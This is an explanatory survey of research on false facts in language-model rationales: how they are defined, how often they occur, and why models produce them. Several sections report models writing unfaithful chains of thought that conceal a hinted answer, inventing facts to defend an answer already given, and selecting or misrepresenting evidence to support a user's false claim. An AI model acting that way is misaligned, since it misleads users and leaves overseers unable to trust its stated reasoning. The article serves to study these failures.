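# False facts in model-written rationales, and whether they predict wrong answers

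## What is a factual fabrication in a model's rationale?

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, commonly give reasons along with their answers to questions. These reasons are called the rationale, and they may come before or after the answer. Rationales tend to include background facts, such as a birth date, the density of a fruit, or the name of someone's father. Some of these are false, and a false one that the model came up with itself is called a factual fabrication.

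StrategyQA is a set of yes/no questions whose answers depend on facts that the questions leave out. One of them, "Did Thomas Greenhill's parents violate the concept of monogamy?", depends on who his parents were. Greenhill, a surgeon, was the last of the 39 children of William and Elizabeth Greenhill, and the expected answer is no. One model's output, among many on the web page *Is it common to see frost during some college commencements?*, instead called him "the illegitimate son of painter Joshua Reynolds and his mistress", defined monogamy as having only one wife or husband, and answered yes. The question doesn't mention Reynolds. The sentence about him reads like an ordinary biographical note, and someone who knew nothing about Greenhill would have no reason to doubt it.

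The same page has clearer examples. According to one rationale, a pear would sink because it is slightly denser than water, but a pear's density is about 0.59 grams per cubic centimetre, against 1 for water. In another, the Marvel comics character Gateway would envy Doctor Who's time machine because he can teleport only within his own timeline, but in the reference explanation he can travel through time without a machine. A third rationale gives a bald eagle's top speed as 30 to 35 miles per hour, while the reference gives 99. The answer was still correct, because the question was whether an eagle would deliver a message before a B-52 bomber, which flies at 650 miles per hour.

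A false fact is an untrue but checkable statement about the world in a model's rationale, so matters of taste don't count. It is a fabrication only if the model is the source. If the question had said that Reynolds was Greenhill's father, a model that repeated the claim would have written a false fact but not fabricated it.

### Reasons before the answer, reasons after it

Ye and Durrett (2022), in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, used few-shot prompting, in which the prompt begins with a few worked examples and the model continues in the same pattern. The model follows the examples in giving its explanation either before the answer, which they call explain-then-predict, or after it, which they call predict-then-explain.

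A model generates text from left to right, so a false fact can affect the answer only if the model writes it before the answer. This held strictly in Ye and Durrett's experiments, because their models always took the most probable continuation and so had fixed the answer before writing any of the explanation. The explanations in the worked examples could still affect the answer, since they come before it. A false fact after the answer may still be a sign that the model lacked relevant knowledge. A model with no idea who Greenhill's parents were might guess the answer and then guess the parents to match. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* documents cases where models answer wrongly and then justify the answer with false claims.

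A chain of thought is a rationale that a model writes step by step before its answer. Users can get one by asking the model to think step by step, or by showing it examples of step-by-step reasoning. These chains are usually short. *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024) presents REVEAL, a dataset of chains from three language models, with human labels on every step. The chains in its main part average 3.4 steps of one sentence each.

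Reasoning models write a longer chain of thought, called a reasoning trace, which often contains retractions and second attempts. Prompting leaves a model's parameters unchanged, but developers of reasoning models change them, often with reinforcement learning that rewards good final answers or good steps. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) stress this difference in *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle*, a survey of 312 papers and company reports. A trace may name the wrong father for Greenhill and retract the name a few lines later, so a study's count of false facts depends on whether it includes retracted ones. Researchers may also be unable to see the full trace, since a company may disclose all of it, a summary, or nothing. A summary without false facts does not show that the trace had none.

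### Four failures that look alike

A false statement in a rationale is easy to mistake for faulty reasoning. Jacovi and colleagues distinguish the two with a short reasoning chain about whether California or Texas has the larger population. In the chain, Texas has 39.53 million people and California has 39.24 million, so the answer is Texas. The Texas figure is false, since the state has roughly 30 million people, but the inference is valid because the conclusion follows from the two numbers.

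The REVEAL annotators therefore judged logic and facts separately. When they judged logic, they assumed that every outside fact was correct and asked only whether a step followed from the question and earlier steps. When they judged facts, they compared individual steps with paragraphs from Wikipedia. The Texas chain passes the logic check but fails the factual one. So does one of the project's trial examples, which is about Jamison Crowder, an American football player. The rationale calls him a baseball player, notes that changing direction in the backfield is part of American football, and concludes that a sentence about Crowder doing so is implausible.

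A logical error is a step that does not follow from the steps before it, even if every fact in them is true. In another trial example, the question is whether black widows have any use for peaches. The rationale contains two true facts, that a black widow is a spider and a peach is a fruit, but its conclusion that the spider would have a use for the peach does not follow from them. The error can also occur in the last step, from the rationale to the answer. Asked whether Christina Aguilera was born in "the forgotten borough", one model on the StrategyQA page wrote that she was born in Staten Island and that people sometimes call Staten Island that, but answered no. A fact-checker that read only the individual statements would find nothing to correct, and the checker on that page rated the reasoning "excellent".

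In practice, factual and logical errors are harder to separate than these examples suggest. Agreement among the REVEAL annotators was 0.49 for facts and 0.46 for logic, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Some steps introduce a new fact and draw an inference in the same sentence, and the annotators had to judge each part as though the other were correct.

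Grounding is a separate property. A statement is grounded if a given source, such as a passage supplied with the question, supports it. Ye and Durrett give an example in which a model had to read a passage and work out how many chapters there are in Yōko Shōji's most famous manga. The model's explanation gave the right title, *Seito Shokun!*, but put the number of chapters at 64, while the passage lists 24. The number 64 appears in a sentence about something else, which researchers had added to the passage as a distraction. The explanation is therefore ungrounded, even though its number came from the passage.

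A rationale can state a true fact that isn't grounded in the input, and the reverse is also possible. One StrategyQA question asks whether a llama could give birth twice during the "War in Vietnam (1945-46)". The model gave the dates 1955 to 1975, which are the usual dates for the Vietnam War, a different war from the one in the question. In Ye and Durrett's test, one passage includes a false claim, planted as a distraction, that the Australian comedian Tim Minchin was a nineteenth-century President of the United States. A rationale that repeated this claim would be grounded in the passage but false.

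A statement can also lack support without being false. Jacovi and colleagues manually checked 40 steps that their retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs did not support, and found that only 19 were false. For most of the others, the paragraphs were relevant, but confirming the step required further knowledge, such as which teams play in the Spanish league. Yu and colleagues recommend a separate label, "unknown", for claims that the available evidence cannot settle, and warn against counting it in a claim's favour.

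The remaining failure is unfaithfulness, which means that the rationale doesn't reflect what actually produced the answer. An unfaithful rationale can still be true and logical throughout. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into the prompt. Models usually adopted the suggestion and then wrote out a derivation that led to it. Two reasoning models from early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, acknowledged the hint in about 25% and 39% of cases respectively. The paper also describes a subtler pattern, in which a model miscalculates the hypotenuse of a triangle as 16 instead of 13, then uses 13 without comment when it adds up the sides, so the final answer is right even though the written steps don't lead to it.

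Barez and colleagues define "faithful" more strictly, requiring the reasoning to be sound as well. The narrower sense is useful because it separates whether the statements in a rationale are true from whether they affected the answer. The Greenhill rationale could well be faithful in this sense. If the model answered yes because it had just written that the father was Reynolds, the text accurately records a mistaken argument. Reading the rationale can't show whether that happened, so researchers have to alter it, for example by inserting a mistake, and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning* uses this approach.

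### What studies mean by "factual"

Researchers don't all use the same words to distinguish truth from grounding. Ye and Durrett call an explanation "factual" when it agrees with the supplied text. Part of their evidence comes from an artificial dataset about invented people. In one example, Danielle is a student, Mary hangs out with Danielle, and the question is who hangs out with a student. Because Danielle is invented, the claim that she is a student can only be checked against the passage.

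In *Analysis of LLM's "Spurious" Correct Answers Using Evidence Information of Multi-hop QA*, Ishii, Inoue and colleagues (2024) examine a different kind of error, a false statement about the world that the model makes from memory. They asked GPT-4 questions without giving it a passage to read and had it write the facts behind each answer as a subject, a relation and an object. Then they compared those facts by hand with reference facts from datasets built on Wikipedia. When asked where Ernest Gottlieb's father was born, GPT-4 named the father as Leopold and the birthplace as Dessau. The birthplace matches the reference, but the father's name was Augustus.

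So a rationale that is "nonfactual" in Ye and Durrett's sense mostly misreads the text the model was given, while in Ishii and colleagues' sense it fails to recall a fact that was not in the text. There is no obvious reason to expect a model to make both errors equally often, or both errors to predict wrong answers equally well, so an average across the two kinds of study would not be meaningful. The same caution applies to REVEAL, whose labels record whether particular Wikipedia paragraphs support a step. Those labels closely match whether the step is true only when the paragraphs are good.

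Even studies that aim to measure truth have to compare rationales with a reference, and references contain mistakes. The reference explanation for "Was Jackson Pollock trained by Leonardo da Vinci?" places Leonardo in the 17th century. The model correctly said he died in 1519, but the checker on the StrategyQA page counted the wrong century as the model's error. It also marked down a rationale for calling Chance, a dog in the film *Homeward Bound*, an American Bulldog, because the reference mentions a golden retriever. Chance is a bulldog; the retriever is Shadow, another dog in the film. The checker also reported a factual error where a model gave 1804 as the birth year of US president Franklin Pierce, although the reference gives 23 November 1804.

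Small numerical discrepancies are hard to classify. In a question about whether a minotaur could swallow a moose whole, the checker flagged the claim that a moose can weigh up to 1,800 pounds because the reference gives a maximum of 1,500. Whether that claim counts as a false fact depends on how much error a study allows in round numbers. A study that allows less will find more false facts in the same rationales.

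### Why fabrication implies no intent

A factual fabrication in a model's rationale is a false statement that came from the model rather than the input, whatever the reason. Unlike in everyday use, the term doesn't imply that the statement was made up on purpose. Researchers more often use the broader term "hallucination", which Yu and colleagues apply to any generated content that lacks support under the terms of the task.

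Yu and colleagues require signs of goal-directed concealment or strategic misrepresentation before they call a falsehood deception. A false answer is not such a sign, even if the model persists in it or contradicts itself. The sentence about Joshua Reynolds could have come from missing knowledge, a faulty inference, training that rewarded confident answers, or concealment, and it would read the same in each case. To support a claim that the model was acting strategically, an experimenter would have to change its incentives or test what information it had access to.

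*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* shows that models can often recognise their own false claims as false when asked about them separately. This does not show that a model used that ability when it wrote the claim, much less that it meant to mislead, although the same behaviour in a person would look a lot like lying.

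## How often do rationales contain false facts?

False facts are common in rationales, but there is no agreed rate. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, found them in 25% to 55% of the sentences in reasoning traces from six open-weight models. Other counts are hard to compare with this one because researchers use different questions, units and rules for what is false.

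### The first step-by-step count

The first careful count was REVEAL, which Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024. Its main part has 1,002 answers, with 3,360 steps in total, from three now-obsolete models (Flan-PaLM-540B, Flan-UL2-20B and a version of GPT-3). The questions came in roughly equal numbers from four sets: StrategyQA; MuSiQue, whose questions link two facts from Wikipedia; Sports Understanding, which is about players and manoeuvres; and Fermi, which asks for estimates such as how much water a school uses in a week.

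Five annotators labelled each item. They marked whether each step was relevant to the question, and whether it introduced a fact, drew an inference or did both. For each factual step, they read up to three Wikipedia paragraphs, one at a time, until they found one that fully supported or contradicted it. They could also mark a step as partially supported or unsupported.

Almost all the steps (98.6%) were relevant, and 87.5% of the inferences were correct, but the paragraphs fully supported only 43.8% of the factual steps. Of the complete chains, 77.3% had at least one step without full support, and 18.5% had a logical error.

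The chain figure is so high partly because chains had about two factual steps on average, and any of them could lack full support. If a chain had two steps, each with an independent 43.8% chance of full support, both would have it 19% of the time. The other 81% of chains would contain at least one step without full support, which is close to the actual 77.3%.

### How many unsupported steps are false?

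Many of the steps that lacked full support were still true. The annotators found no support for 38.6% of the factual steps, and the hand check of 40 such steps found 19 false. If that sample is representative, about 18% of all factual steps were unsupported and false. The paragraphs contradicted roughly another 10%, going by the dataset's label counts. That would make a little under 30% of factual steps false, about half of the 56% that lacked full support. This estimate is rough because 40 steps is a small sample and some of the partly supported steps may also be false.

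Some steps went unsupported because the search failed to find the right evidence. In 6 of the 21 true cases, it returned irrelevant paragraphs. In another, the step referred to the basketball player Jaylen Brown only as "Brown", and the software meant to fill in full names had not done so. The Fermi questions added to the problem because Wikipedia is unlikely to have facts such as a school's weekly water use. Jacovi and colleagues knew this but included the questions for variety.

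A medical audit found a similar gap between flagged and actual hallucinations. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), an automatic checker flagged 606 instances in answers to questions about European heart-disease guidelines, but only 284 (47%) were true hallucinations. Another 235 were the checker's mistakes, and the remaining 87 came from differences between sources or between versions. The match with 19 out of 40 is probably a coincidence because the tasks are so different, but in both cases, treating every flag as a false fact would have roughly doubled the count.

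The REVEAL labels are also uncertain because agreement among the annotators was only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement. Jacovi and colleagues set aside 224 further answers, 18% of the total, because each had a step on which no three of the five annotators chose the same label. In about a quarter of the disputed factual steps, the disagreement was over background knowledge that the annotators had to supply themselves, and in a tenth it was over averages or ranges.

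The error rates exclude these answers. The discarded chains were also longer, averaging 5.1 steps against 3.4, so they had more chances to contain a false fact. The 77.3% figure may therefore be too low for the whole collection. With labels this noisy, a difference of a few percentage points between two models would mean little.

### Open reasoning models in 2026

Atmakuru and Goyal made their count as part of an experiment on training. They sampled 200 traces per model on each of two question sets and had a language model label every sentence. The first set, TriviaQA, has general trivia questions, and the second, QuALITY, asks about particular stories and articles. Those texts were in the models' training data but were not provided when the models answered.

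| Model | QuALITY: share of sentences with a false fact | QuALITY: number of such sentences | TriviaQA: share of sentences with a false fact | TriviaQA: number of such sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 205 | 42% | 959 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51% | 243 | 32% | 844 |
| Qwen3-14B | 44% | 252 | 27% | 712 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 49% | 250 | 29% | 688 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 54% | 295 | 39% | 978 |
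| OLMoE-1B-7B | 55% | 315 | 46% | 827 |

Every model had a higher share of false sentences on QuALITY but more false sentences per trace on TriviaQA, because its traces there were much longer. Qwen3-14B wrote about 13 sentences per trace on TriviaQA and 3 on QuALITY, which works out to 3.6 false sentences per trace on TriviaQA and 1.3 on QuALITY. Neither figure gives the share of traces with at least one false fact. If the false sentences were spread evenly, nearly every TriviaQA trace would have one, but if they were concentrated in some traces, many others could have none.

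Atmakuru and Goyal sampled only traces that ended in a correct answer, which probably lowers the measured rate of false facts if false facts tend to accompany wrong answers. They also left out questions that a model got right on every attempt, which probably raises the rate because those questions are the easiest. It isn't clear which effect is larger. The labels also add error, since automatic checkers can be wrong as often as the one in the cardiology audit.

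Among the three smaller Qwen3 models, the TriviaQA rate fell from 42% to 27% as model size rose from 4 billion to 14 billion parameters. There seems to be no comparable count for the much stronger commercial models, which might be expected to have still lower rates.

### Frontier models: mostly final answers

For the newest frontier models, published figures on factual accuracy mostly cover final answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares it with Mythos 5 on factual questions answered from memory. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often, and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The benchmark AA-Omniscience also scores answers. Claude Fable 5 ranked first on it for recalling facts but 15th on a measure of how often models answer wrongly when they could have declined or admitted ignorance, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article about the model's release.

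*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) measures hallucination as the share of untruthful answers or false judgments, so the higher rates it reports for reasoning models do not show how many false facts their reasoning traces contained.

In *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B answered about 56% of TriviaQA questions correctly with reasoning switched on. An evaluation that scores only answers gives all of these full credit. Yet in Atmakuru and Goyal's sample of correct TriviaQA answers from the same model, 32% of the sentences in the reasoning contained a false fact.

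The closest thing to a count for frontier models comes from *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026), which examined 237 solutions to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions. The solutions came from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were frontier models at the time. Physicists checked 174 solutions for the first false step, language models checked all 237, and the lead author settled disagreements. They found a false step in 107 solutions (45%), including 24 of the 154 that had a correct answer.

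These figures count wrong equations and false claims about earlier steps as well as false facts, and Yeadon and colleagues had removed questions that only tested factual recall, so the figures are not rates of false facts. They recorded only the first false step in each solution, so a solution with one error counts the same as a solution with ten. The models wrote these solutions as numbered steps on request, so the count misses errors in any reasoning they did not show.

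### Law and medicine

A bar-exam essay is nearly all rationale, and its citations are easy to check. For *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law school graduate checked the laws and precedents cited in 189 answers by two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o. The graduate found that 66.9% of the precedents and 14.8% of the laws were false. Between 23% and 35% of citations by o3, the reasoning model, were false, depending on the prompt, compared with about 12% of GPT-4o's, both with and without worked examples. But o3 also cited far more. Without worked examples, it made 681 citations and GPT-4o made 103, so the rate per citation does not show how many false citations a reader would find in an essay.

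In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA* (2025), expert reviewers judged whole responses about life cycle assessment (LCA), the study of a product's environmental impact from manufacture to disposal. They found incorrect or misleading information in 37.2% of responses, with rates from 25% for the three best models to 62.5% for DeepSeek-R1. Some of those responses had accurate answers, but the reviewers objected to the explanation or even the formatting. The figure therefore covers more than false facts, though it includes some that checking only the answers would miss.

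Medical audits often count false facts together with claims that the input does not support. In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025), a language model judged the chains of thought and counted a claim as a hallucination if either the patient's record or medical knowledge did not support it. GPT-4o had the fewest errors of the models compared, but this category does not separate false medical facts from misread records. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) counts misread input separately and reports it in 9.66% of the audits of one system, ColaCare. The rate was at most about 10% on text questions but reached 42% on one set of image questions. A system that misreads a scan may still have all its medical facts right, so these percentages do not measure how often rationales contain false facts.

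### Harder questions and retracted claims

These rates would change with the questions. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), 14 recent models answered 70 factual questions, and about 96% of their first answers were correct. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash got only about 28% right on SimpleQA-Verified, a deliberately difficult set. These are again final answers, and the models differ, but a model that can't recall the answer may well be unreliable on the surrounding facts too. The bar-exam audit offers more direct evidence. The models cited the Code of Criminal Procedure less than any other subject, and 41.4% of those citations were false, the highest share of any subject.

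Researchers also have to decide which statements and traces to include. Gekhman and colleagues collected 100 traces per question from Gemini 2.5 Flash and checked the facts in them by web search. They labeled a trace "hallucinated" if it contained at least one false fact. They discarded traces that contained no facts or contained facts the search could not settle. Long traces have more facts and so more chances to be discarded, which could make the remaining traces look cleaner than the full set. Their main results compare the accuracy of answers from clean and hallucinated traces but do not include how common each kind was.

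They also excluded statements that only gave the model's answer to the question. Otherwise, every trace that stated the model's wrong answer would contain a false fact, and the count would partly measure how often the model answered wrongly.

False claims that a model later retracts are the hardest to classify. In an example from Atmakuru and Goyal, a trace places Mount Everest in Arizona and gives its height as 3,000 metres, then withdraws both claims and reaches the correct answer. They point out that the trace as a whole is arguably factual despite the two false statements. Their definition of a hallucination covers any false statement in the trace, so their figure of 25% to 55% presumably includes retracted claims. Yeadon and colleagues use a different rule, under which a model may abandon an approach without penalty, but any false claim made along the way counts as an error. For example,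 a solution may apply conservation of energy correctly and then abandon it without error, but an incorrect application counts as a false step even if nothing later depends on it.

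## Why do models state false facts while justifying an answer?

A model may state a false fact because it never learned the true one. But models often reject their own false statements when asked about them separately, so missing knowledge can't explain every case. Sometimes other text in the context misleads the model, or the model has already given an answer and writes whatever supports it. Training can then make the model more likely to repeat the same false fact.

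### Missing knowledge

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word, and picks one of the likelier ones. After "Thomas Greenhill was the son of", a name has to come next. If training has left no strong association with the right name, the probability spreads over other plausible names, and the model still picks one, producing a sentence that reads as smoothly as a true one.

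In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between facts a model saw in training but failed to learn and facts it never saw. They tested reasoning models on Requests for Comments, the public documents that define internet protocols, because these form a closed body of facts that anyone can check. They collected 439 questions that contained no errors but consistently drew false answers, and compared the reasoning on these with the reasoning on 500 questions answered correctly.

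The traces for the failed questions averaged 53 claims, about 7 of them false. The successful traces averaged 37 claims, with about one false claim for every four traces. Words such as "perhaps" and "maybe" appeared 37 times in the average failed trace and 17 times in the average successful one. The models' uncertainty was therefore visible in their reasoning, but Lu and colleagues describe the final answers, which were short, as overconfident.

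Their analysis assumes that training data are incomplete but accurate. Real training data also contain false and outdated statements, which *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) lists as another source of error. The paper also points out that models learn associations in one direction. A model that can name someone's mother may fail to name that mother's child, so whether it can recall a fact can depend on how the question is phrased.

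### Interference from the surrounding text

Researchers can test for missing knowledge by asking the model for the fact on its own. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, did this in four steps:

1. The model under test solves a problem, and the researchers record its reasoning and answer.
2. A larger model judges the answer. If the answer is correct, the procedure stops.
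3. If the answer is wrong, the larger model finds the earliest sentence that sends the reasoning off course. It decides whether that sentence contradicts something earlier, such as a condition in the problem, or is false in itself.
4. If the sentence is false in itself, the larger model rewrites it as a standalone question. The model under test then answers this question without seeing the original problem. A wrong answer counts as a knowledge gap. A correct answer suggests that the model had the knowledge and that the context interfered.

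The problems were all mathematical, so the "facts" were calculations and formulas. In one example, a model correctly listed the proper divisors of 220 but gave their sum as 304 instead of 284.

In the main test, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with four billion parameters, answered 66.3% of 2,500 problems correctly. Another 22.8% of the problems were errors from interference, 7.1% were contradictions and 3.8% were knowledge gaps. Interference therefore accounted for 68% of the wrong answers, which Hu and colleagues round to nearly 70%. That percentage is a share of all the errors, including the contradictions, which were not retested as standalone questions. When the other errors were retested that way, the model answered about 86% correctly.

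When another large model, GPT-OSS-120B, was the judge, interference made up 59% of wrong answers, and the model under test answered 83% of the standalone questions correctly. The two judges gave similar totals, but they may have classified individual traces differently.

A correct standalone answer is also imperfect evidence of interference. Models can give different outputs on different attempts, so the model might sometimes have got the step right in its original context too, and the procedure doesn't test for this. The rewritten question may also be easier, because it picks out the relevant quantities and requires only one calculation. Finally, the procedure discards every trace with a correct answer, so it can't show what causes the false facts in those traces.

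Hu and colleagues tested the effect of context more directly in a separate experiment. They had the larger model add misleading but irrelevant information to existing problems without changing the correct answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 89.7% to 75.1% correct, and Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the reasoning version, fell from 94.8% to 81.5%. On two harder sets, the drops were between 6 and 8.4 percentage points. These results don't show whether the extra context lowered accuracy by leading the models to make false statements or in some other way, such as leading them to use the wrong number.

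The same kind of interference can affect facts about the world. In an example from *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, a mention of *The Lion King* strengthens a model's association with Elton John, who wrote songs for the film, which makes a false statement about him more likely. But there is no good reason to apply the 68% figure to such facts. A small model can usually add up a few numbers when that is its only task, but it may never have learned who a seventeenth-century surgeon's parents were. Knowledge gaps are probably more common in rationales about people and events than in mathematical ones.

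### Support for an answer already given

Once a model has written "No", that word is part of the context for the rest of its output, and a consistent explanation has to support it. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues tested what happens when the answer is wrong. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and LLaMA2-70B-chat, all now obsolete, three sets of 500 yes/no questions.

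One set of questions asked whether a number was prime. Another asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. The last gave a list of flights and asked whether they connected two cities. The correct answer was always yes for the primes and always no for the senators and flights, so a model would need a specific falsehood to defend a wrong answer, such as a factor, a senator or a flight that didn't exist.

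GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 began with "Yes" or "No" in 96% and 98% of their responses, respectively. Zhang and colleagues argue that answering first makes mistakes more likely, because testing whether a number is prime or tracing a route takes a series of steps that depend on one another, and a model can do only a limited amount of computation before its first token. The average error rates were 60% for GPT-3.5, 83% for GPT-4 and 67% for LLaMA2-70B-chat.

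GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677. The product is 9685. When asked about the factor in a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 does not divide 9677. In another case, it stated that John P. Hale, a senator for New Hampshire, had graduated from Bowdoin College and later attended the University of Pennsylvania Law School. When asked separately whether the University of Pennsylvania was Hale's alma mater, it answered no and named Bowdoin.

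The researchers repeated this check for every wrong answer:

| Model | Flights: false claims recognised | Primes: false claims recognised | Senators: false claims recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 396 of 410 | 125 of 339 | 98 of 153 |
| GPT-4 | 417 of 442 | 346 of 374 | 323 of 435 |
| LLaMA2-70B-chat | 474 of 487 | 215 of 248 | 257 of 265 |

Averaged over the three tasks, GPT-3.5 identified 67% of its false claims as false, GPT-4 87% and LLaMA2-70B-chat 94%. The claims they did not identify could reflect a lack of knowledge. GPT-4 did not reject 112 of its 435 false claims about senators, and GPT-3.5 did not reject most of its false factorisations.

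The prime results may overstate the models' knowledge. The correct answer to the follow-up question about a factor was always no, so a model that tended to answer no would get the original question wrong and the follow-up right without doing any arithmetic. When the researchers reran the test in March 2024, GPT-4 got 494 of the 500 primes wrong and rejected its own false claims in 478 of those cases, which is what that tendency would produce. The Hale example is better evidence of knowledge because GPT-4 supplied the correct college.

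Asking the models to think step by step provides better evidence that early commitment matters. With this prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 made no mistakes on the senator questions, and their average error rates fell to 9% and 4%. Writing the reasoning before the answer would not have been enough if the models had lacked the facts. However, LLaMA2-70B-chat did not improve overall. Both GPT models also again got more than half the questions wrong when each question combined three cases, such as three states.

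A model can also commit itself to a false claim partway through its reasoning. In one of the step-by-step responses, GPT-3.5 wrote that there were three flights from city E, although there were only two. To list three, it invented a flight to city C. When asked separately, it recognised that this flight did not exist. The researchers suggest that models learn to treat what they have already written as true because the published writing they are trained on seldom shows an author making a mistake and correcting it.

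#### False claims that follow one another

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) examines the same question for long factual answers, which needn't begin with a yes or no. Chakrabarti divided the rate of unsupported claims after an unsupported claim by the rate after a supported one. This ratio rose with model size, from 1.08 for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters to 1.71 for one with 8 billion.

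In the larger model, about 29% of claims were unsupported when the previous claim was supported, and a ratio of 1.71 implies about 50% when the previous claim was unsupported. The larger model made fewer unsupported claims in total, but they were more likely to come in runs.

Some of this clustering may occur because neighbouring claims tend to concern the same obscure subject. Chakrabarti partly controlled for this by using only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, although one part of an answer can still be harder than another. He also found that the model's uncertainty about its next token rose sharply at the first unsupported claim, then halved within a single token. The model's disagreement with a larger model took three to five tokens to halve. A model can therefore soon treat its own guess as settled information, because the guess makes the following words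 easy to predict.

#### Commitment before the first word

Putting the reasons first should prevent a model from defending an answer it has already written, but it may not help if the model has in effect settled on an answer before writing anything. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) looked for signs of this in five small models that were not trained as reasoning models. The researchers recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) just before the chain of thought began, and used the average difference between activations in "yes" and "no" cases to predict the final answer.

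The predictions scored between 0.81 and 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) on questions about whether a sentence about sports was plausible. They were less accurate on logic puzzles, where the models benefited most from writing out their reasoning. This suggests that the models often worked out the logic answers as they wrote but had largely decided the sports answers beforehand.

Cox and colleagues then altered the model's activations as it wrote, to push it towards the opposite answer. In one example, the model had originally given a true premise and the correct answer. With its activations altered, it switched to the wrong answer and wrote that Lionel Messi, the footballer, is a basketball player. The wrong answer followed logically from this invented premise. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the wrong answer didn't follow from them.

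This shows that pressure towards an answer can produce false facts, but not how often it does so in normal use. The researchers also kept applying the pressure while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer directly as well as through the reasoning. They had little success changing the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

#### Reasoning models

No one seems to have directly repeated the snowballing experiment on reasoning models. The closest test is *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025), which covers 15 models, including some reasoning models. Each model was asked 4,834 pairs of questions that reversed the same comparison, such as whether film A came out later than film B and whether B came out later than A. One answer in each pair should be yes and the other no.

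Some models tended to answer yes to both a question and its reverse, or no to both, and often changed the facts to fit. For example, a model might give one release date for a film in its first response and a different date in its second, so that the same answer seemed right both times. At other times, a model kept its facts but changed its argument. One accepted that a river in India could be north or south of a salt flat in Argentina, then rejected the comparison as meaningless when the question was reversed.

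Arcuschin and colleagues counted a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the error matched a general leaning towards yes or no. The share of pairs counted was 13.5% for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. These figures include changed arguments as well as changed facts, so the rate for false facts alone would be lower.

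A longer reasoning budget slightly raised the rate at which Claude stated false facts. On some questions, Claude declined to answer for lack of information when it had a short budget, but with a long budget it wrote more and invented reasons for a yes or no.

The leaning may not have caused the false facts. Rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls, and those facts may then determine the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues consider this less likely, partly because the leaning could to some extent be read from the models' activations before the reasoning began, but they don't claim to have settled which caused which.

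In ordinary use, the user often supplies the answer to be defended. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested models on health, science and general knowledge, with wording that ranged from neutral to a firm demand for an article supporting a false claim. Reasoning models did slightly better overall than the same models with reasoning switched off, but failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims.

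The researchers read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. They often found small factual errors in the early evidence, which later steps built on. They report this in 82% of cases, but it is unclear whether that means 82% of all 240 responses or only of the 57% whose reasoning expressed doubt. About 12% contained fabricated evidence, nearly always when the user had demanded evidence-based writing.

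Sathyanathan and colleagues also report "deceptive behavior" in 43% of the responses, meaning that the model selected or misrepresented evidence. This alone doesn't show that the model intended to deceive.

Lu and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they put three false statements about internet protocols into each question. When the final answer was still false, the models accepted only 26% of the planted statements and corrected or rejected the rest. But the average trace also contained about five false facts of the model's own. In some traces, the model noticed the planted error but still defended the question's premise with other facts it had invented.

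### Rewards for the final answer

The causes described so far operate while a model is writing, but training can make their effects last. Developers often train reasoning models with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. The model makes several attempts at a question, and training makes the text of the successful attempts more likely, reinforcing any false sentences in them as much as the true ones.

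Atmakuru and Goyal tested whether models memorise false facts in this way. They trained the six models whose false sentences they had counted on 3,609 questions each from TriviaQA and QuALITY, with eight attempts per question. They took false facts from attempts that had reached the right answer and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the false fact and three other plausible options. They counted choosing the false fact as "recall".

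They saved copies of the model, called checkpoints, at intervals during training and gave each checkpoint these questions. The memorization score for a false fact is:

**average recall at all later checkpoints − recall at the last checkpoint before training on the fact**

For example, Qwen3-4B chose the false facts from QuALITY 69.83% of the time before training on them and 75.68% afterwards, so its score was the difference, 5.85 percentage points. Because the score averages over later checkpoints, a brief rise has little effect on it.

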